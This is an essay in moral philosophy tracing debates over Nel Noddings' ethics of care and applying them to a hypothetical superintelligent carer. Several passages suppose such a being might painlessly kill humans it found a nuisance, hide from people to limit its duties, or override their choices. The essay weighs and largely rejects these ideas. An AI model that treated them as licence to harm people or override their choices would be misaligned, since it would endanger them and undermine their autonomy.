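Noddings writes about these limits from the position of the more capable party, who decides whether to take in the cat or shoot the rat. If a superintelligence stood to people roughly as people stand to animals, and applied her criteria to them, she would not have to accept the result, because she denies that a moral judgment must hold for everyone in a similar position. But to uncover problems, she does ask what would happen if everybody gave up meat, and we can use this reversal for the same purpose.

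| Case in *Caring* | What Noddings thinks she owes | The reversed case |
|---|---|---|
| Her cat | Continuing care | People a superintelligence already looks after |
| A stray cat | Help when it turns up in need | Strangers like them who ask for help |
| A rat | No pain without justification | People it has never had dealings with |
| Starving children far away | Nothing directly, though she may choose to help | Possibly nobody, if it can reach everyone |

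The third row is the worrying one. Shared humanity stops one person from refusing a relation with another, and a superintelligence would not share it. Noddings says she has no relation with rats and is unlikely to form one, and a superintelligence could say the same of people. The growth criterion might not oblige it to care for them either. A mind that developed much faster than ours might find the difference between a child and an adult as slight as we find the changes in a cat.

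That would leave the duty about pain, which is fairly weak. If a superintelligence had the permissions that Noddings gives people, it would be allowed to hurt humans when nothing else would relieve suffering among its own kind, and to kill them painlessly when they were a nuisance. She would surely find this abhorrent, but does anything in her theory rule it out?

People respond far more richly than cats or rats. Noddings says her cat offers no intellectual or spiritual growth for her to nurture, but people clearly do. They can explain what they want, complain that the carer has misunderstood them, and use help in ways nobody planned. They don't have to be the carer's equals, since infants easily satisfy the criteria. A superintelligence would find plenty of room for growth if it looked at what care can bring out in a person, but much less if it looked for a future in which the person could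 care for it in return. Noddings says only that growth may "perhaps" include mutual caring, which suggests that she doesn't require it. But she also says that we inevitably judge response by comparison with human response, and a superintelligence that took itself as the standard could rank people very low.

People can also ask for things. Noddings holds that we must respond as one-caring when someone has addressed us, and she denies that we have an obligation to the rat largely because it never addresses us. Anyone who had asked a superintelligence for help, or argued with it, would have a stronger claim to care than the rat. If people had built it and worked alongside it, their history with it would also be closer to the cat's, although here the less capable party would have taken in the more capable one.

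Noddings could object that the reversal is illegitimate. She says morality is defined in the human domain and would not exist without human affection and our reflection on it. She puts infants above pigs because human morality grows out of human caring. She never claims that stronger beings may set the terms for weaker ones, so a superintelligence could not simply borrow her argument to set terms for humans. I think this objection succeeds, but only in denying a superintelligence that permission.

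If morality needs human affection and a superintelligence has none, nothing in *Caring* gives it a reason to look after people. If it has affections like ours, perhaps because people formed its character, its ethic would share the human starting point, and it would have much the same reason as a human being not to refuse people care.

The result in the fourth row of the table is better for people. Most of Noddings' reasons for rejecting universal care concern limited time and energy. She says that a carer's energies are finite, that she fears the stranger because he may ask for something she can't give without hardship, and that obligation must be limited if people are realistically to meet it. A superintelligence might be able to attend to a hungry child in another country without taking anything from anyone nearer. If it could reach the child and see him respond, it would not have Noddings'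 excuse, and the relation criterion would seem to oblige it to care for him. Under her theory, it would then have far greater obligations than a human carer, at least towards anyone it could not properly refuse.

This assumes that a superintelligence could be engrossed in millions of people at once, which is much more than answering them all. Even a carer with endless energy would still face people whose needs were incompatible. Noddings faces a similar conflict between her cats and the wild birds she likes in her garden. She feeds the cats well, hangs bells on their collars and puts the bird baths out of reach, but otherwise lives with the conflict.

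The closest thing in *Caring* to a carer of this kind is a god. Noddings discusses the biblical story in which God orders Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, and says that a "Mother-God" would have to respond caringly to both and would not use them so painfully to teach her other children a lesson. She doesn't consider whether such a god might decline the relation. Later she remarks that if God exists, the human role in maintaining God must be trivial. Together, these passages suggest that a vastly superior carer could owe care to people who contributed almost nothing to its existence. But they are asides in an argument about religion, and a mother already has a relation with her children.

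Even a superintelligence that refused any relation with people might owe them more than freedom from pain. Benz-Schwarzburg and Wrage (2023), in *Caring animals and the ways we wrong them*, argue that many animals form caring relationships with one another, and that these are valuable both in themselves and for the animals' welfare. Farms, zoos and laboratories often prevent or disrupt these relationships. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence could wrong people by breaking up families and friendships, even if it did so painlessly and had never taken on the role of carer.

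The criteria give least protection to people who don't know that the superintelligence exists, because they cannot address it. It could limit its obligations by staying hidden. Noddings can object to a carer who hides for that reason, since she says that a retreat diminishes the carer's ethical ideal when it becomes an avoidance of the call to care. But a superintelligence might hide for people's sake and still look after them. If completion requires them to recognize its care, hiding makes completion impossible, and the superintelligence would be in the position that Noddings took towards the starving children, free to help them but not obliged to.

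## 1990 to 2012: Is care a relation or a quality of the carer?

The first critics of *Caring* worried more about the carer than about the people Noddings left out. In a 1990 symposium on the book in the feminist philosophy journal *Hypatia*, Claudia Card, Sarah Hoagland and Barbara Houston objected that the care Noddings described went in one direction and that women would go on providing it. Noddings replied that caring is an attribute of relations, not a virtue that one person has to keep exercising whatever happens to her. Much of the later debate was about this reply, because some philosophers, including Michael Slote, thought caring was such a virtue.

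### The 1990 symposium

Card objected to Noddings' use of the word "reciprocity". For Noddings, a baby who smiles at his mother has reciprocated. Card called this receptivity, according to Mazzocco's *Reading Summary* (2003), a set of notes on Rosemarie Tong's survey *Feminist Thought*. For Card, reciprocity means giving back something of equal value, and most people use the word her way. If a neighbour looked after your garden all summer and you only smiled at him, he would hardly say that you had reciprocated.

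Noddings had said plainly that she did not mean an exchange, so she can use "reciprocity" in her own sense. But the word also suggests a fair arrangement, and a baby's smile can't make an arrangement fair. A mother may be delighted with her baby and still be exhausted, short of money and unable to leave the house.

In Mazzocco's account, Hoagland pointed out that we expect children, students and patients to outgrow their dependence on mothers, teachers and therapists, and concluded that such relations are poor models for morality in general. She disliked the control that Noddings permits the carer, and sometimes requires of her. She also thought that the inequality in these relations comes from a difference in power, and that Noddings was wrong to describe it as a difference in ability. Finally, she argued that if the best carers never stop, whatever the harm to themselves, a woman who imitates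 them will get her moral identity from always attending to others, and being moral will amount to being exploited.

Zhao (2011), in *Relational Self, Nel Noddings's and Emmanuel Levinas's Ethics, and Education*, quotes Hoagland's conditions for any ethic of caring meant to replace principles. It must allow for ethical behaviour towards what is foreign to us, take account of oppression, acknowledge a self that is separate as well as related, and include a vision of change. Zhao agrees that mothering is the wrong model and adds that a mother loves her child because he is hers. A boy could never care for anyone, even his own mother, as she cared for him, so we cannot require everybody to care as she does. This is a little unfair to Noddings, who asks the boy to remember being cared for and act on the memory, which he can do without feeling what his mother felt.

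Houston warned that advocating an ethic of care to women could be dangerous. A woman's devotion may be admirable and still keep her with a man who mistreats her. Years later the philosopher Barbara Applebaum argued that caring has intrinsic value. In *Abstractions Can't Be Good But They Can Be Dangerous*, Houston (1998) replied that Applebaum might be right, and that we should reject her thesis for that very reason. A true claim can do harm, for example by encouraging people to praise caring without asking who does it and what they lose by it.

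Noddings answered the charge of exploitation by saying that she expected everybody, men included, to act as carer, and that this would free women from doing all the caring. In her later essay on global caring, she adds that in mature relationships we expect people to swap the roles of carer and cared-for regularly.

That describes how people ought to live, but the critics had asked what would happen to women among people who do not live that way. Noddings observes in the same essay that professional women often pay their childcare workers badly, and that school counsellors tell clever girls they are too smart to teach small children, while hardly anyone encourages boys to become nurses. Her remedy is to give boys practice in caregiving, which she calls the "incubator of caring", because most people learn to care by looking after somebody. In *The Ethics of Care*, Held (2006) puts much of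 the blame on inadequate public provision. She argues that daughters carry the burden of ageing parents because society fails to take responsibility for old people, and that with better services a busy daughter and her mother could stay close through an occasional phone call.

### If nobody can exploit the carer

These objections depend on the carer being someone others can exhaust or exploit. If the carer is a superintelligence that does not tire and that nobody can coerce, Card's complaint about unequal return loses most of its force, because people would not wrong it by giving it only a smile. Houston's worry and Hoagland's remark about exploitation no longer apply.

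Mazzocco reports Sheila Mullett's view that a woman cannot truly care for someone if economic, social or psychological pressure forces her to. People might still doubt, for the same reason, the care of a machine whose makers trained it to care and gave it no alternative, even if it later became much stronger than they were. But a mother does not choose to be moved by her baby's crying either, and few would call her care inauthentic because of that.

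Hoagland's other objections become more serious when the carer is a superintelligence. A brilliant doctor who can only advise has more ability than her patient but no power over him beyond what he allows her. A superintelligence that only gave advice might be in a similar position, at least if people could still ignore it. One that also ran the hospitals, the water supply and the courts would have power over them. Noddings' examples of unequal meetings do not help much here, because they mostly concern how much each party can see. People might also never outgrow their dependence on a superintelligence, unlike children, who outgrow their dependence on their mothers.

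Noddings' own reply, that taking turns protects human carers, also mostly fails to carry over, because people could rarely, if ever, take a turn at caring for a superintelligence. They could still care for each other. But if Noddings is right that people learn to care by giving care, a machine that took over nursing, teaching and raising children would deprive them of the practice that teaches them. A superintelligence that wanted people to be caring would therefore have a reason to leave some of this work to them, even where it could do it better.

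### Slote's case for the carer's motive

According to Katz (2007), the philosopher Milton Mayeroff had already treated caring as essentially a trait of the carer's character. At the 1999 meeting of the Philosophy of Education Society, Slote argued that care ethicists should adopt this view, because the value of relationships cannot explain why we admire people who care.

Slote thought that we admire a mother's care because of her motive, rather than because her bond with her infant is valuable. If the value of the bond explained our admiration, the infant's openness to her love would be just as praiseworthy, since he is half of the bond. An older child would also be as obligated to take things from his parents as they are to give them. Both conclusions seem silly, so we must admire the mother for something that the infant lacks. Slote also gave the example of a devoted tutor to a child with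 a severe learning disability. We admire the tutor even though it might be better if the child needed no tutor.

Slote then turned to care that its recipient never learns about. He agreed that the carer has partly missed her aim, and that people who refuse to acknowledge a benefit may deserve some criticism. But he read Noddings as also claiming that the carer becomes less admirable, and he rejected this because it would make her goodness depend on luck. He thought that if she has done everything possible and reasonable, her unacknowledged efforts are as praiseworthy as successful ones.

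Noddings does not seem to have held quite the view that Slote rejected, since she gave the carer full moral credit even when care failed through no fault of the carer. Slote's argument therefore shows that the recognition condition is a bad test of the carer, but does not refute it as a claim about relations.

Slote's motive is also more demanding than the word suggests. A caring person must inform herself, respond to the other as a particular person and be absorbed in helping him, so wishing him well is not enough. Slote did not want to belittle relationships either. He said that facts about biology help to explain why marriage matters, but marriage may matter more in our lives than the biology does. In the same way, motives might explain the value of caring relationships without being more important than the relationships.

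The two philosophers agreed about a harder case, in which a woman who loves her family refuses to kill one member even though it is the only way to save the rest. Slote argued that love alone could explain her refusal, though she seems to be obeying a moral rule that has nothing to do with love. He compared her to an uncle who hates his three nephews, all of whom want to study medicine. If the uncle pays for the eldest, a friendly neighbour will spend his own savings elsewhere and the younger two will get nothing. Paying would therefore do the most harm overall, but the uncle refuses because he cannot bear to earn the eldest's gratitude. Nobody thinks that hatred comes with its own moral rules, so his hatred alone has kept him from bringing about the worst result, and love alone could likewise keep someone from bringing about the best result.

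Noddings thought this was right, and quoted a passage from *Caring* in which someone is tempted to sacrifice a sick, unmarried man to save several others. As she reaches towards him, she feels his fear and trust, and her long practice in receiving people holds her back. Noddings declined to make this a principle, and acknowledged that some would call it a lack of guts.

Slote and Noddings explain this reluctance differently, however. Slote explains it by the carer's motive alone, and he thought humanitarian concern for strangers could have the same effect, though he left the argument for another occasion. In Noddings' passage the man has to be present, and the carer even wonders whether she can avoid his eyes. A superintelligence protecting a city whose people it never met would need the reluctance Slote describes.

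### Why Noddings starts from the relation

Noddings gave a "respectful 'no'" to the proposal that care should become one of the virtues. She admitted in *Two Concepts of Caring* that when she began her work in 1979 she had not noticed that the word can mean either a virtue or an attribute of relations. That may be why Sander-Staudt (2006) includes Noddings' 1984 book among works that treat care as a virtue. Noddings did not object to people speaking of a caring doctor or a caring parent, but she thought a theory should not start from that use of the word.

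Her reason came from a conversation with Jim Gibbs, an anthropologist at Stanford. She had supposed that caring was a universal human attribute, but Gibbs persuaded her that it might not be, and that all people instead share the desire to be cared for. Infants absolutely need care, while adults in individualistic cultures may only want others to treat them with respect, from some distance. Noddings wrote that this desire is not moral in itself, but because it is universal, we can reasonably take the caring relation as a primitive good, one whose value does not derive from anything else. All efforts to establish or maintain such relations then have moral worth.

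The argument shows less than Noddings wanted, since something everyone wants might not be the foundation of ethics. But it explains why she looks at care from the point of view of the person receiving it. People who want to be cared for usually want to feel it, and they would not be satisfied just to hear that someone meant well.

Noddings's and Slote's views on the credit due to infants later came closer together. In 1999, defending the credit she gave to recipients, Noddings complained that traditional theories offered no way to recognize anything distinctively moral in what a responsive baby contributes. In the later essay, she says that we do not credit the infant, the student or the patient with moral virtue, but we do recognize how much they do to sustain the relation. She thereby concedes most of what Slote had argued about praise.

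Noddings still disagreed with Slote about whether the relation or the virtue comes first. In the same essay she says that we may call people caring if they regularly establish and maintain caring relations, which makes the virtue depend on the relation. Slote thinks the relation gets its value from the virtue. A superintelligence that always hid from the people it looked after would have established no caring relations. Slote could still call it caring, but Noddings could say only that it was trying to care.

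They also disagreed about luck. Slote thought a theory was defective if it made a carer's goodness depend on how others received her. Noddings accepted some dependence, writing, "My goodness is not entirely my property." A patient teacher, for example, is patient partly because her students cooperate. Noddings added that a carer's control is always shared. This is true of human carers, who can't make anyone respond freely, but a superintelligence might be able to predict and arrange people's responses so well that it shared very little control.

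Held mostly sides with Noddings. She thinks a caring person needs more than good motives and must also be able to do the work of care and take part in caring relations. Someone who can't is trying to be caring but isn't yet a caring person. Held also observes that two people with excellent dispositions can have a hostile relationship that helps neither of them, as two conscientious sisters might while looking after the same father. We will not find the problem by assessing each sister separately.

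Yet Held relaxes the condition for people who cannot respond to their caregiver, such as those with severe mental illness. Held says it still makes sense to speak of a caring relation, because the caregiver may be trying to form one or must imagine one. This is a humane view of a nurse whose patient cannot answer, but it is much less clear that Held would extend it to a carer who imagined a relation with people who could have answered if the carer had let them know she was there.

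### "Some day you'll thank me for this!"

Noddings explains the two kinds of caring with a familiar type of teacher, who works hard, wants her students to succeed, knows what they need and holds them to it. Noddings says students often remember such teachers as saying, "Some day you'll thank me for this!" She calls these teachers virtue carers and gives them moral credit, but thinks their efforts often misfire and that the students who most need a caring relation suffer most.

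A relational carer begins by listening. Noddings distinguishes expressed needs, which the cared-for shows or states, from assumed needs, which the carer attributes to him. Schools run largely on assumed needs, since somebody has to decide that children should learn to read before they ask to. Noddings accepts this. But if a student tells his mathematics teacher that he hates school, and mathematics most of all, Noddings thinks the teacher should put the syllabus aside for a while and talk to him, perhaps about something else. Once he trusts the teacher, he may agree to work at the subject, or they may decide that he can reasonably do without it. Noddings considers either outcome worthwhile.

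Noddings' suspicion of imagining oneself in another's place extends to the Golden Rule. She thinks we should, as nearly as possible, treat people as *they* would like to be treated.

The teacher is a weak example to use against Slote, though. He requires a carer to respond to the other person as a particular individual, and this teacher may have decided what her students need before she met them, in which case she would fail his test too. Noddings' label "virtue carer" covers both people who follow a fixed plan without listening and people who listen closely, adjust to what they hear and still get no response, perhaps because the student has learned to distrust all teachers. Her criticism applies mainly to the first kind, while Slote's theory was meant for the second.

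The teacher's phrase shows that she expects a response and is prepared to wait for it. Some students do thank such teachers when they are thirty. Noddings' 1984 definition doesn't specify when the response must come, so it is hard to say whether late thanks show that a caring relation existed all along or only start one. The second answer seems more natural, since the student didn't feel cared for at fifteen and a later change of mind can't alter that.

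A superintelligence would be tempted to behave like this teacher, and would have a better excuse, because it might predict what someone would want on reflection better than he could. Asking him might then seem a waste of time, and its assumptions about his needs would often be correct. But people who talk to a good teacher sometimes discover needs that neither they nor the teacher had in mind beforehand, which is partly why Noddings says that carers should identify needs within caring encounters. A prediction made without the conversation might miss a need that first arises during it.

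### Caring and caregiving

Noddings separates caring, which is a way of meeting other people, from caregiving, which is a kind of work, paid or unpaid. Diemut Bubeck came close to equating the two. In her definition, as Held quotes it, caring for someone means meeting a need he could not possibly meet himself, through an activity in which face-to-face interaction is crucial. Cooking for a small child is therefore care, but a wife who cooks for a husband who could cook for himself is only providing a service. Bubeck does not require the carer to feel anything in particular, which helps her argue that the state can and often should provide care.

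Held thinks one case refutes Bubeck's definition of care. Someone looks after a child while wishing the child dead, and hides this from everyone, including the child. Held says Bubeck's account gives this care as much moral worth as that of an affectionate carer who intends what is best for the child. She thinks a world in which people give care out of goodwill is better than one in which they give it out of ill will, even if the child grows up just as well. She says she cannot fully argue for this, and a strict utilitarian would not accept it.

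Bubeck could also answer that her definition only says which activities are care, and that we can judge the carer's motive separately. A surgeon who despises his patients, for example, still performs surgery. But we would then need another word for what the child lacks.

Held believes that hidden ill will makes things worse even when the child never learns of it. If she is right, it would be odd for goodwill to count only when somebody notices it. Although Held puts relations first and does not draw this conclusion herself, her case gives some support to the view that a carer nobody knows about still cares.

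Noddings agrees with Held. Her classic example is Nurse Ratched in *One Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, who should care for her psychiatric patients but clearly does not. She also mentions Mengele, the doctor at Auschwitz, and the American doctors of the Tuskegee syphilis study. None of these examples is a clean objection to Bubeck, because these caregivers harmed the people in their charge, and Bubeck could deny that they met those people's needs. Held's deceiver is a better test because the child gets everything he needs except goodwill.

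Someone merely provides when she meets a need without a caring attitude. There is then no caring relation either, because Noddings defines the relation as including the attitude. The deceiver merely provides, and so would a machine that kept people healthy but had no concern for them. Held describes a similar case at the national level, a welfare system that pays people what justice requires, but grudgingly and without interest in whether they are better off. A carer who has the attitude but whose care never reaches anyone is a different case, and the theories classify her differently.

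| View | Must the carer meet the need? | Must she have a caring attitude? | Must the cared-for respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck, on care | Yes, and face-to-face contact is crucial | No | The definition does not mention it |
| Slote, on the caring person | She must do what she reasonably can | Yes | No |
| Held, on the caring person | Her work must roughly meet the standards of good care | Yes | Normally, unless he is unable to |
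| Noddings, on the caring relation | Not always, but she must try to answer him | Yes | Yes |

Bubeck's definition requires the carer to meet the person cared for face to face. A superintelligence that secretly repaired a city's water supply would be excluded for that reason, not because the residents fail to respond. Held considers this requirement too strict even for human beings, since it would mean that someone in a rich country who works to help people in a poor one without meeting them is not caring for them.

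Held also borrows a comparison from the philosopher Sara Ruddick, in which a father hands his small son over to a day-care worker. Both hug and reassure the boy, but the father does this work because of their relationship, while the worker probably has a relationship with the boy because of the job. A superintelligence that people had built to look after them would begin in the worker's position. It could still care, as good day-care workers do. Held doubted that machines could replace most of the labour of care, because that labour is already relational, but this reason would not apply to a machine that could take part in relations.

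### The friend who will not leave

Halwani (2003) proposed making care ethics part of virtue ethics, which starts from good character. A virtuous person has the practical wisdom to judge whether an intimate relationship is worth having, and Halwani thought care ethics needed reason to play this role. One of his cases started a dispute over people who reject the care they receive.

A woman's husband has begun to abuse her verbally and psychologically. She loves him and wants to save the marriage, which she cannot see is hopeless. Her friend can see that the husband neither loves nor respects her. Noddings says that a carer's motives shift towards the projects of the cared-for. Halwani thought that her theory therefore required the friend to help preserve the marriage, and that a friend who refused would, in Noddings' terms, be acting under a diminished ethical ideal. He took this to show that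 we should treat care as a virtue, which would let the friend refuse out of care.

Noddings had already denied that carers must support every project. Nelsen (2009), in *Caring as an Epistemic Relationship*, quotes Noddings' 2002 book *Starting at Home*, where she says that carers sometimes have to infer a need that the other person rejects, then begin a dialogue that should end in a decision nearly acceptable to both. Suppose the dialogue fails, and the woman still takes her friend's disapproval as a sign that the friend doesn't care. Noddings writes that caring is then perhaps "at its height" from the virtue perspective but has "lapsed" from the relational one, and that it is best to face this.

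The added supposition matters because a woman can think her friend is wrong about her husband and still know that the friend means well. She then rejects the advice but recognizes the care, so Noddings' condition poses no problem. The difficulty arises only if she concludes that her friend has stopped caring.

For that version, Nelsen turned to the American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce, who divided experience into three parts. When someone comes to stand beside you, you feel air move on your arm, then notice it, then judge that the person's movement caused it. Nelsen argues that care also needs a judgment of this third kind. We cannot care by accident, so the woman can see an act as caring only by judging what her friend intended, and people get such judgments wrong. Nelsen concludes that she may be mistaken, and that her friend can continue to act from care despite her mistake.

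Peirce also held that any belief may turn out to be false, and Nelsen applies this to both women. The friend should doubt her own reading of the marriage, and the wife should be open to finding out what her friend meant. Nelsen describes two lesser forms of caring. In one, the friend never mentions the abuse but makes kind gestures that leave the wife feeling better. In the other, she acts on the needs she infers, without enough response from the wife to guide her. Nelsen thinks she should do this hesitantly and keep trying to draw the wife back into a full relationship.

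In *Caring's "Third"*, Stengel (2009) replied that Halwani and Nelsen both sounded like "Kantians talking caring". In her view caring does not *require* anything, so it cannot require the friend to support the marriage, and Halwani's case loses its force. If the wife does not accept what her friend does as caring, neither has failed on her own. There is no caring relation between them, which is a reason to talk. Her example is a teacher who lets her class have a break after a morning of standardized tests. Most of the students think she is looking after them, but one thinks she is lazy and wants a break herself. He and the teacher lack a shared view of what counts as caring, and Stengel thinks people reach one by talking.

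Stengel is probably right about what Noddings meant, and her reply removes the apparent contradiction. But it gives the friend little help when the wife has stopped answering the phone. Nelsen offers more guidance, and he is right about mistakes, since the student who thinks his teacher is lazy is wrong about her. His view also carries a risk, because controlling people often believe that those who resist them have misunderstood. Nelsen relies on the carer's self-doubt to limit that risk.

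Nelsen tells the friend to hesitate because she might be wrong about the marriage, but a superintelligent carer that was nearly always right about such things would have little reason to doubt itself. If we still think it should not break up the marriage against the woman's wishes, our reason must be that the decision is hers, even when she decides badly.

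## 2012 to 2026: Must care be taken up by its receiver?

Helpers who are sure they know best often override the people who depend on them, and disabled people have long complained about it. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay answered the complaint by making Noddings' condition stricter. Noddings had said there is no caring relation unless the cared-for recognizes the care. Kittay says the carer's actions are "not yet care" until the other person takes them up as care, which she calls "uptake".

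Kittay's daughter Sesha has severe cognitive and physical disabilities. Wilson's *Review of Eva Feder Kittay, Learning from My Daughter* describes her as nearly 50, unable to talk and in need of help with just about everything. So Kittay could hardly advise disabled people to do without care, and she needed a way to tell care from interference. *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability* (2011) criticizes theories of justice that tie dignity to independence, arguing that everyone is dependent at some time and that people without disabilities are only "temporarily abled".

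### What uptake is

Kittay explained the idea to Potma at a London conference in 2016, in the interview *The completion of care as taking up of another's actions as care*. She prefers not to say that people receive care, because that makes them sound passive. She told Potma how Peggy, Sesha's caregiver, was once trying to get Sesha to do exercises her therapist had recommended. Sesha paid no attention, and Peggy eventually followed Sesha's eyes and realized that she was watching a leaf fall.

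The story shows how much a carer can miss when she has a plan, but not that Sesha saw Peggy's attention as care. Kittay's account may not require that she did. In a 2012 tribute to Noddings, Kittay compared caregiving to a dance in which the caregiver leads, the cared-for takes the cue, and a skilful caregiver tries something else if one approach fails. Someone can take part in such a dance without any opinion about the caregiver's motives.

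Kittay allows uptake to vary with the receiver's condition. She told Potma that unconscious people cannot consciously take up care, but their bodies can. When the carer is dealing with someone's subjectivity, that person must "in some way" endorse what the carer does. Suppose a nurse treats the bedsores of a man in a coma. On Kittay's view, his healing skin can complete her care. If he wakes up and tells her to stop, the healing should no longer be enough. Otherwise, a forced injection would become care as soon as the body absorbed it. Bodily uptake can therefore replace endorsement only where endorsement is impossible.

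### Care as an achievement

Kittay draws her main argument for uptake from Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which distinguishes task words such as "hunt", "treat" and "travel" from achievement words such as "find", "cure" and "solve". A task word describes what somebody is doing, whether or not it works, while an achievement word requires something further to be true. A woman who searches all morning for her keys has not found them if the keys she turns up are her neighbour's. The adverb "assiduously" can describe her searching but not her finding. Ryle also observed that people usually know what they are trying to do, but may have to check whether they have done it.

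Kittay argues that "care" in its full moral sense, which she writes as CARE, is an achievement word like "cure". A doctor has cured a patient only if the patient is well again, and a carer has achieved CARE only if the cared-for receives her attentions as caring. Kittay admits that this is not always as clear-cut as a cure. In everyday speech "care" looks like a task word, since a man who says he is caring for his father this month is telling us how he spends his days. If Kittay is right, a carer can be sure of her motives and still be wrong about whether she has achieved CARE.

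If someone's caring fails only because the other person does not take it up, Kittay allows us to call her altruistic, heroic or good-hearted, but not to praise her as a carer. Kittay is harsher than Noddings, who gave such a carer full moral credit, and much harsher than Slote, who thought she was as admirable as a carer who succeeds.

Kittay's best-known example comes from a 2011 article about Ashley X, a severely disabled American girl whose parents had doctors stop her growth so she would stay small enough for them to lift and look after at home. In the example, someone tries to water a parched plant with a glass of clear liquid that turns out to be vinegar. Kittay thinks most of us would agree that this person has failed to care for the plant, despite good intentions.

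Many people will agree, but if the glass had held water, the woman would have cared for the plant without the plant knowing it. So the example suggests that care has to do some good, not that the receiver must recognize it as care. Curing is limited as an example in the same way, since a patient can get well without knowing that a doctor helped.

Kittay can reply that uptake differs by kind of receiver, and that a plant takes up care by growing while a person has to do something more. But her critics dispute this further requirement, and neither example supports it. Any support for it has to come from what she says about people whom others manage for their own good.

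### "They will thank me later"

Kittay told Potma that a carer acts maternalistically when she decides for herself what is good for the other person. If nothing counts as care until the other person takes it up, the carer has to find out what that person wants and needs from their own perspective. Kittay grants that this is not always possible beforehand. Parents often act without knowing what their children want, and tell themselves that the children will thank them later. If the children never do, Kittay says, then maybe it wasn't care, whatever the parents intended.

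Noddings' demanding teacher used nearly the same phrase to reassure herself, but for Kittay it is a bet the carer may lose. Suppose a father makes his daughter practise the violin for eight years. At 30 she may be glad he did, or she may remember only the arguments. Until then, on Kittay's view, he can't be sure he was caring for her. Noddings' 1984 definition left open whether late uptake can still complete the care, and Kittay's "not yet" suggests that it can. A cure may also take months to show, but the father's case is stranger. If he died when his daughter was 12, nobody could say whether he had cared for her in this respect.

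Requiring uptake protects best against paternalism when an adult can speak, the carer asks him, and he says no, because she cannot then tell herself that she is caring for him anyway. It also gives a conscientious carer a reason to ask before she acts. It does less to restrain a controlling carer, who can always believe that the thanks are still to come. If Kittay set a deadline for uptake, she would have to condemn many good parents, but without one the protection is rather weak.

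If care requires uptake, the cared-for may have duties too. The subtitle of Kittay's 2014 chapter on the completion of care mentions a duty to receive care graciously. Such a duty fits her theory, because if a carer cannot succeed alone, someone who treats good and welcome care with contempt stops the carer from achieving what she set out to do. An old man who needs and wants help with dressing may owe his helper some cooperation and courtesy.

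This duty could easily undo the protection that uptake is meant to provide. The old man is safe from interference only if he can withhold his endorsement, and Noddings thought that demanding a response was inconsistent with caring. We can avoid the conflict by applying the duty only to care he wants, so that he may always decline help but should not humiliate the helper. This limit would be hard to maintain in practice, because people who depend heavily on a carer may go along with things they dislike when they feel they ought to be gracious.

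### Bennett's case against recognition

Bennett (2023), in *Degrees of Care*, attributes to both Noddings and Kittay what he calls the recognition claim, that a carer has cared for someone if and only if that person sees what she did as caring. He thinks recognition matters but denies that care requires it. The dispute is over whether recognition is necessary, but his formula also makes it sufficient, which is a little too strong. Neither Noddings nor Kittay would say that a successful fraud cares for his victim.

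One of Bennett's complaints is that Noddings accepts almost anything as a response, including open acknowledgement, energetic work on a project and a general glow of well-being. A teacher whose student is working hard cannot tell whether she has anything to do with it, so she cannot learn from his response how to care for him better. She would have to rely on what such behaviour usually means, but care ethicists are supposed to attend to the particular student.

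This is a good objection to treating cheerful or energetic behaviour as proof that care has been received. It does not refute recognition as a condition of care, because a condition can be necessary and still be hard to check. For example, I am forgiven only if my friend has forgiven me, even though I cannot always tell from his manner whether he has. The objection is stronger against Noddings' later wording, which requires the cared-for to respond in a way the carer can detect.

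Bennett also uses Noddings' remarks about "ethical heroism" against her. If people may generously act as though they feel cared for, a carer could fail completely and never find out. But this shows only that a person can respond without recognizing any care, and Noddings can say that the care is then incomplete. Her real difficulty is that she also says the heroic person contributes to "the caring relation", which by her own definition does not exist in this case.

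Bennett thinks that Noddings and Kittay confuse care with good care. If a hurried nurse is brusque and forgets a patient's pillow, we usually say that she gave him poor care rather than none. A definition that allows only care or its absence leaves out poor care. This argument is broader than the complaint about varied responses, because it counts against making any kind of success part of the meaning of "care", whether recognition, a bodily response or a met need. All of these could still be conditions of good care.

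The charge applies better to Noddings' "if and only if" than to Kittay, who distinguishes everyday care from CARE. For Kittay, the hurried nurse could be giving care without CARE, so Bennett would have to object that she sets the moral standard in the wrong place, not that she has lost the distinction.

### The patient who never knew

Bennett's clearest counterexample is a coma patient who develops pneumonia. The doctors treat and cure the pneumonia, but he remains in the coma, unaware of both the treatment and the cure. So by Kittay's own comparison with medicine, an achievement does not depend on its receiver's awareness.

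This case refutes the view that all care requires conscious recognition. It doesn't refute the view that care requires a bodily response, because the infection cleared, and Kittay had already said in 2016 that an unconscious person's body can take up care. The case also shows nothing about people who are awake, from whom Kittay expects more.

A better test would be a hospital pharmacist who notices that two of a patient's prescriptions would interact dangerously and has one changed before it reaches him. He is awake all week but never hears about the change, and he goes home well. Most people would say the pharmacist had taken good care of him. Kittay would have to deny this, or say that he endorsed the pharmacist's work in advance when he agreed to let the hospital look after him. The second answer is plausible, but it makes uptake much less demanding, because he endorsed a general arrangement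 and never took up her action as care. It would not cover a superintelligence that secretly repaired a city's water supply unless the residents had agreed to something similar.

Bennett has two further doubts about the comparison with curing. He thinks care is less like "cure" than like "treat", since we can say that someone is caring for a patient just as we can say that a doctor is treating him. He also quotes Marian Barnes, who observes that treatment is supposed to end the need for it, while care has no end point. A carer who has met today's needs still watches for new ones. This is true, but it does not settle whether care is an achievement, because some achievements last for years, such as keeping a secret or keeping a garden alive through a drought.

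Bennett also argues that the vinegar example does not carry over to people, because a person, unlike a plant, can benefit from a carer's intentions. She can see that her carer is sincerely trying, know that his efforts will fail to meet her needs, and still be better off for feeling that he wants to care for her. Kittay says this herself. A boy might bring his feverish mother a bowl of soup so salty that she can't eat it, and she may be delighted.

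This observation helps Kittay. The boy's mother benefits because she recognizes what he is doing, and she would not have benefited if she had thought the soup was a prank. Bennett has shown that the plant is poor evidence for uptake, but his own point about people suggests that recognition sometimes provides most of the benefit. His point counts much more strongly against the view that care has to meet the need it aims at than against Kittay's view.

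Bennett finally accuses Kittay of merely giving the word "care" a new meaning. She denies it and says that a strong, widely shared intuition supports her. He answers that an intuition doesn't prove a moral claim, however many people share it. That seems right, but he also relies on ordinary experience when he insists that poor care is still care.

### Tronto and the fourth phase

Kittay had counted the political theorist Joan Tronto as an ally. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), Tronto divided care into four phases. People notice a need, take responsibility for it, and then do the work of meeting it. In the last phase, care-receiving, the person cared for responds. Tronto thought this phase necessary because carers can misjudge a need or meet it in a way that causes new problems.

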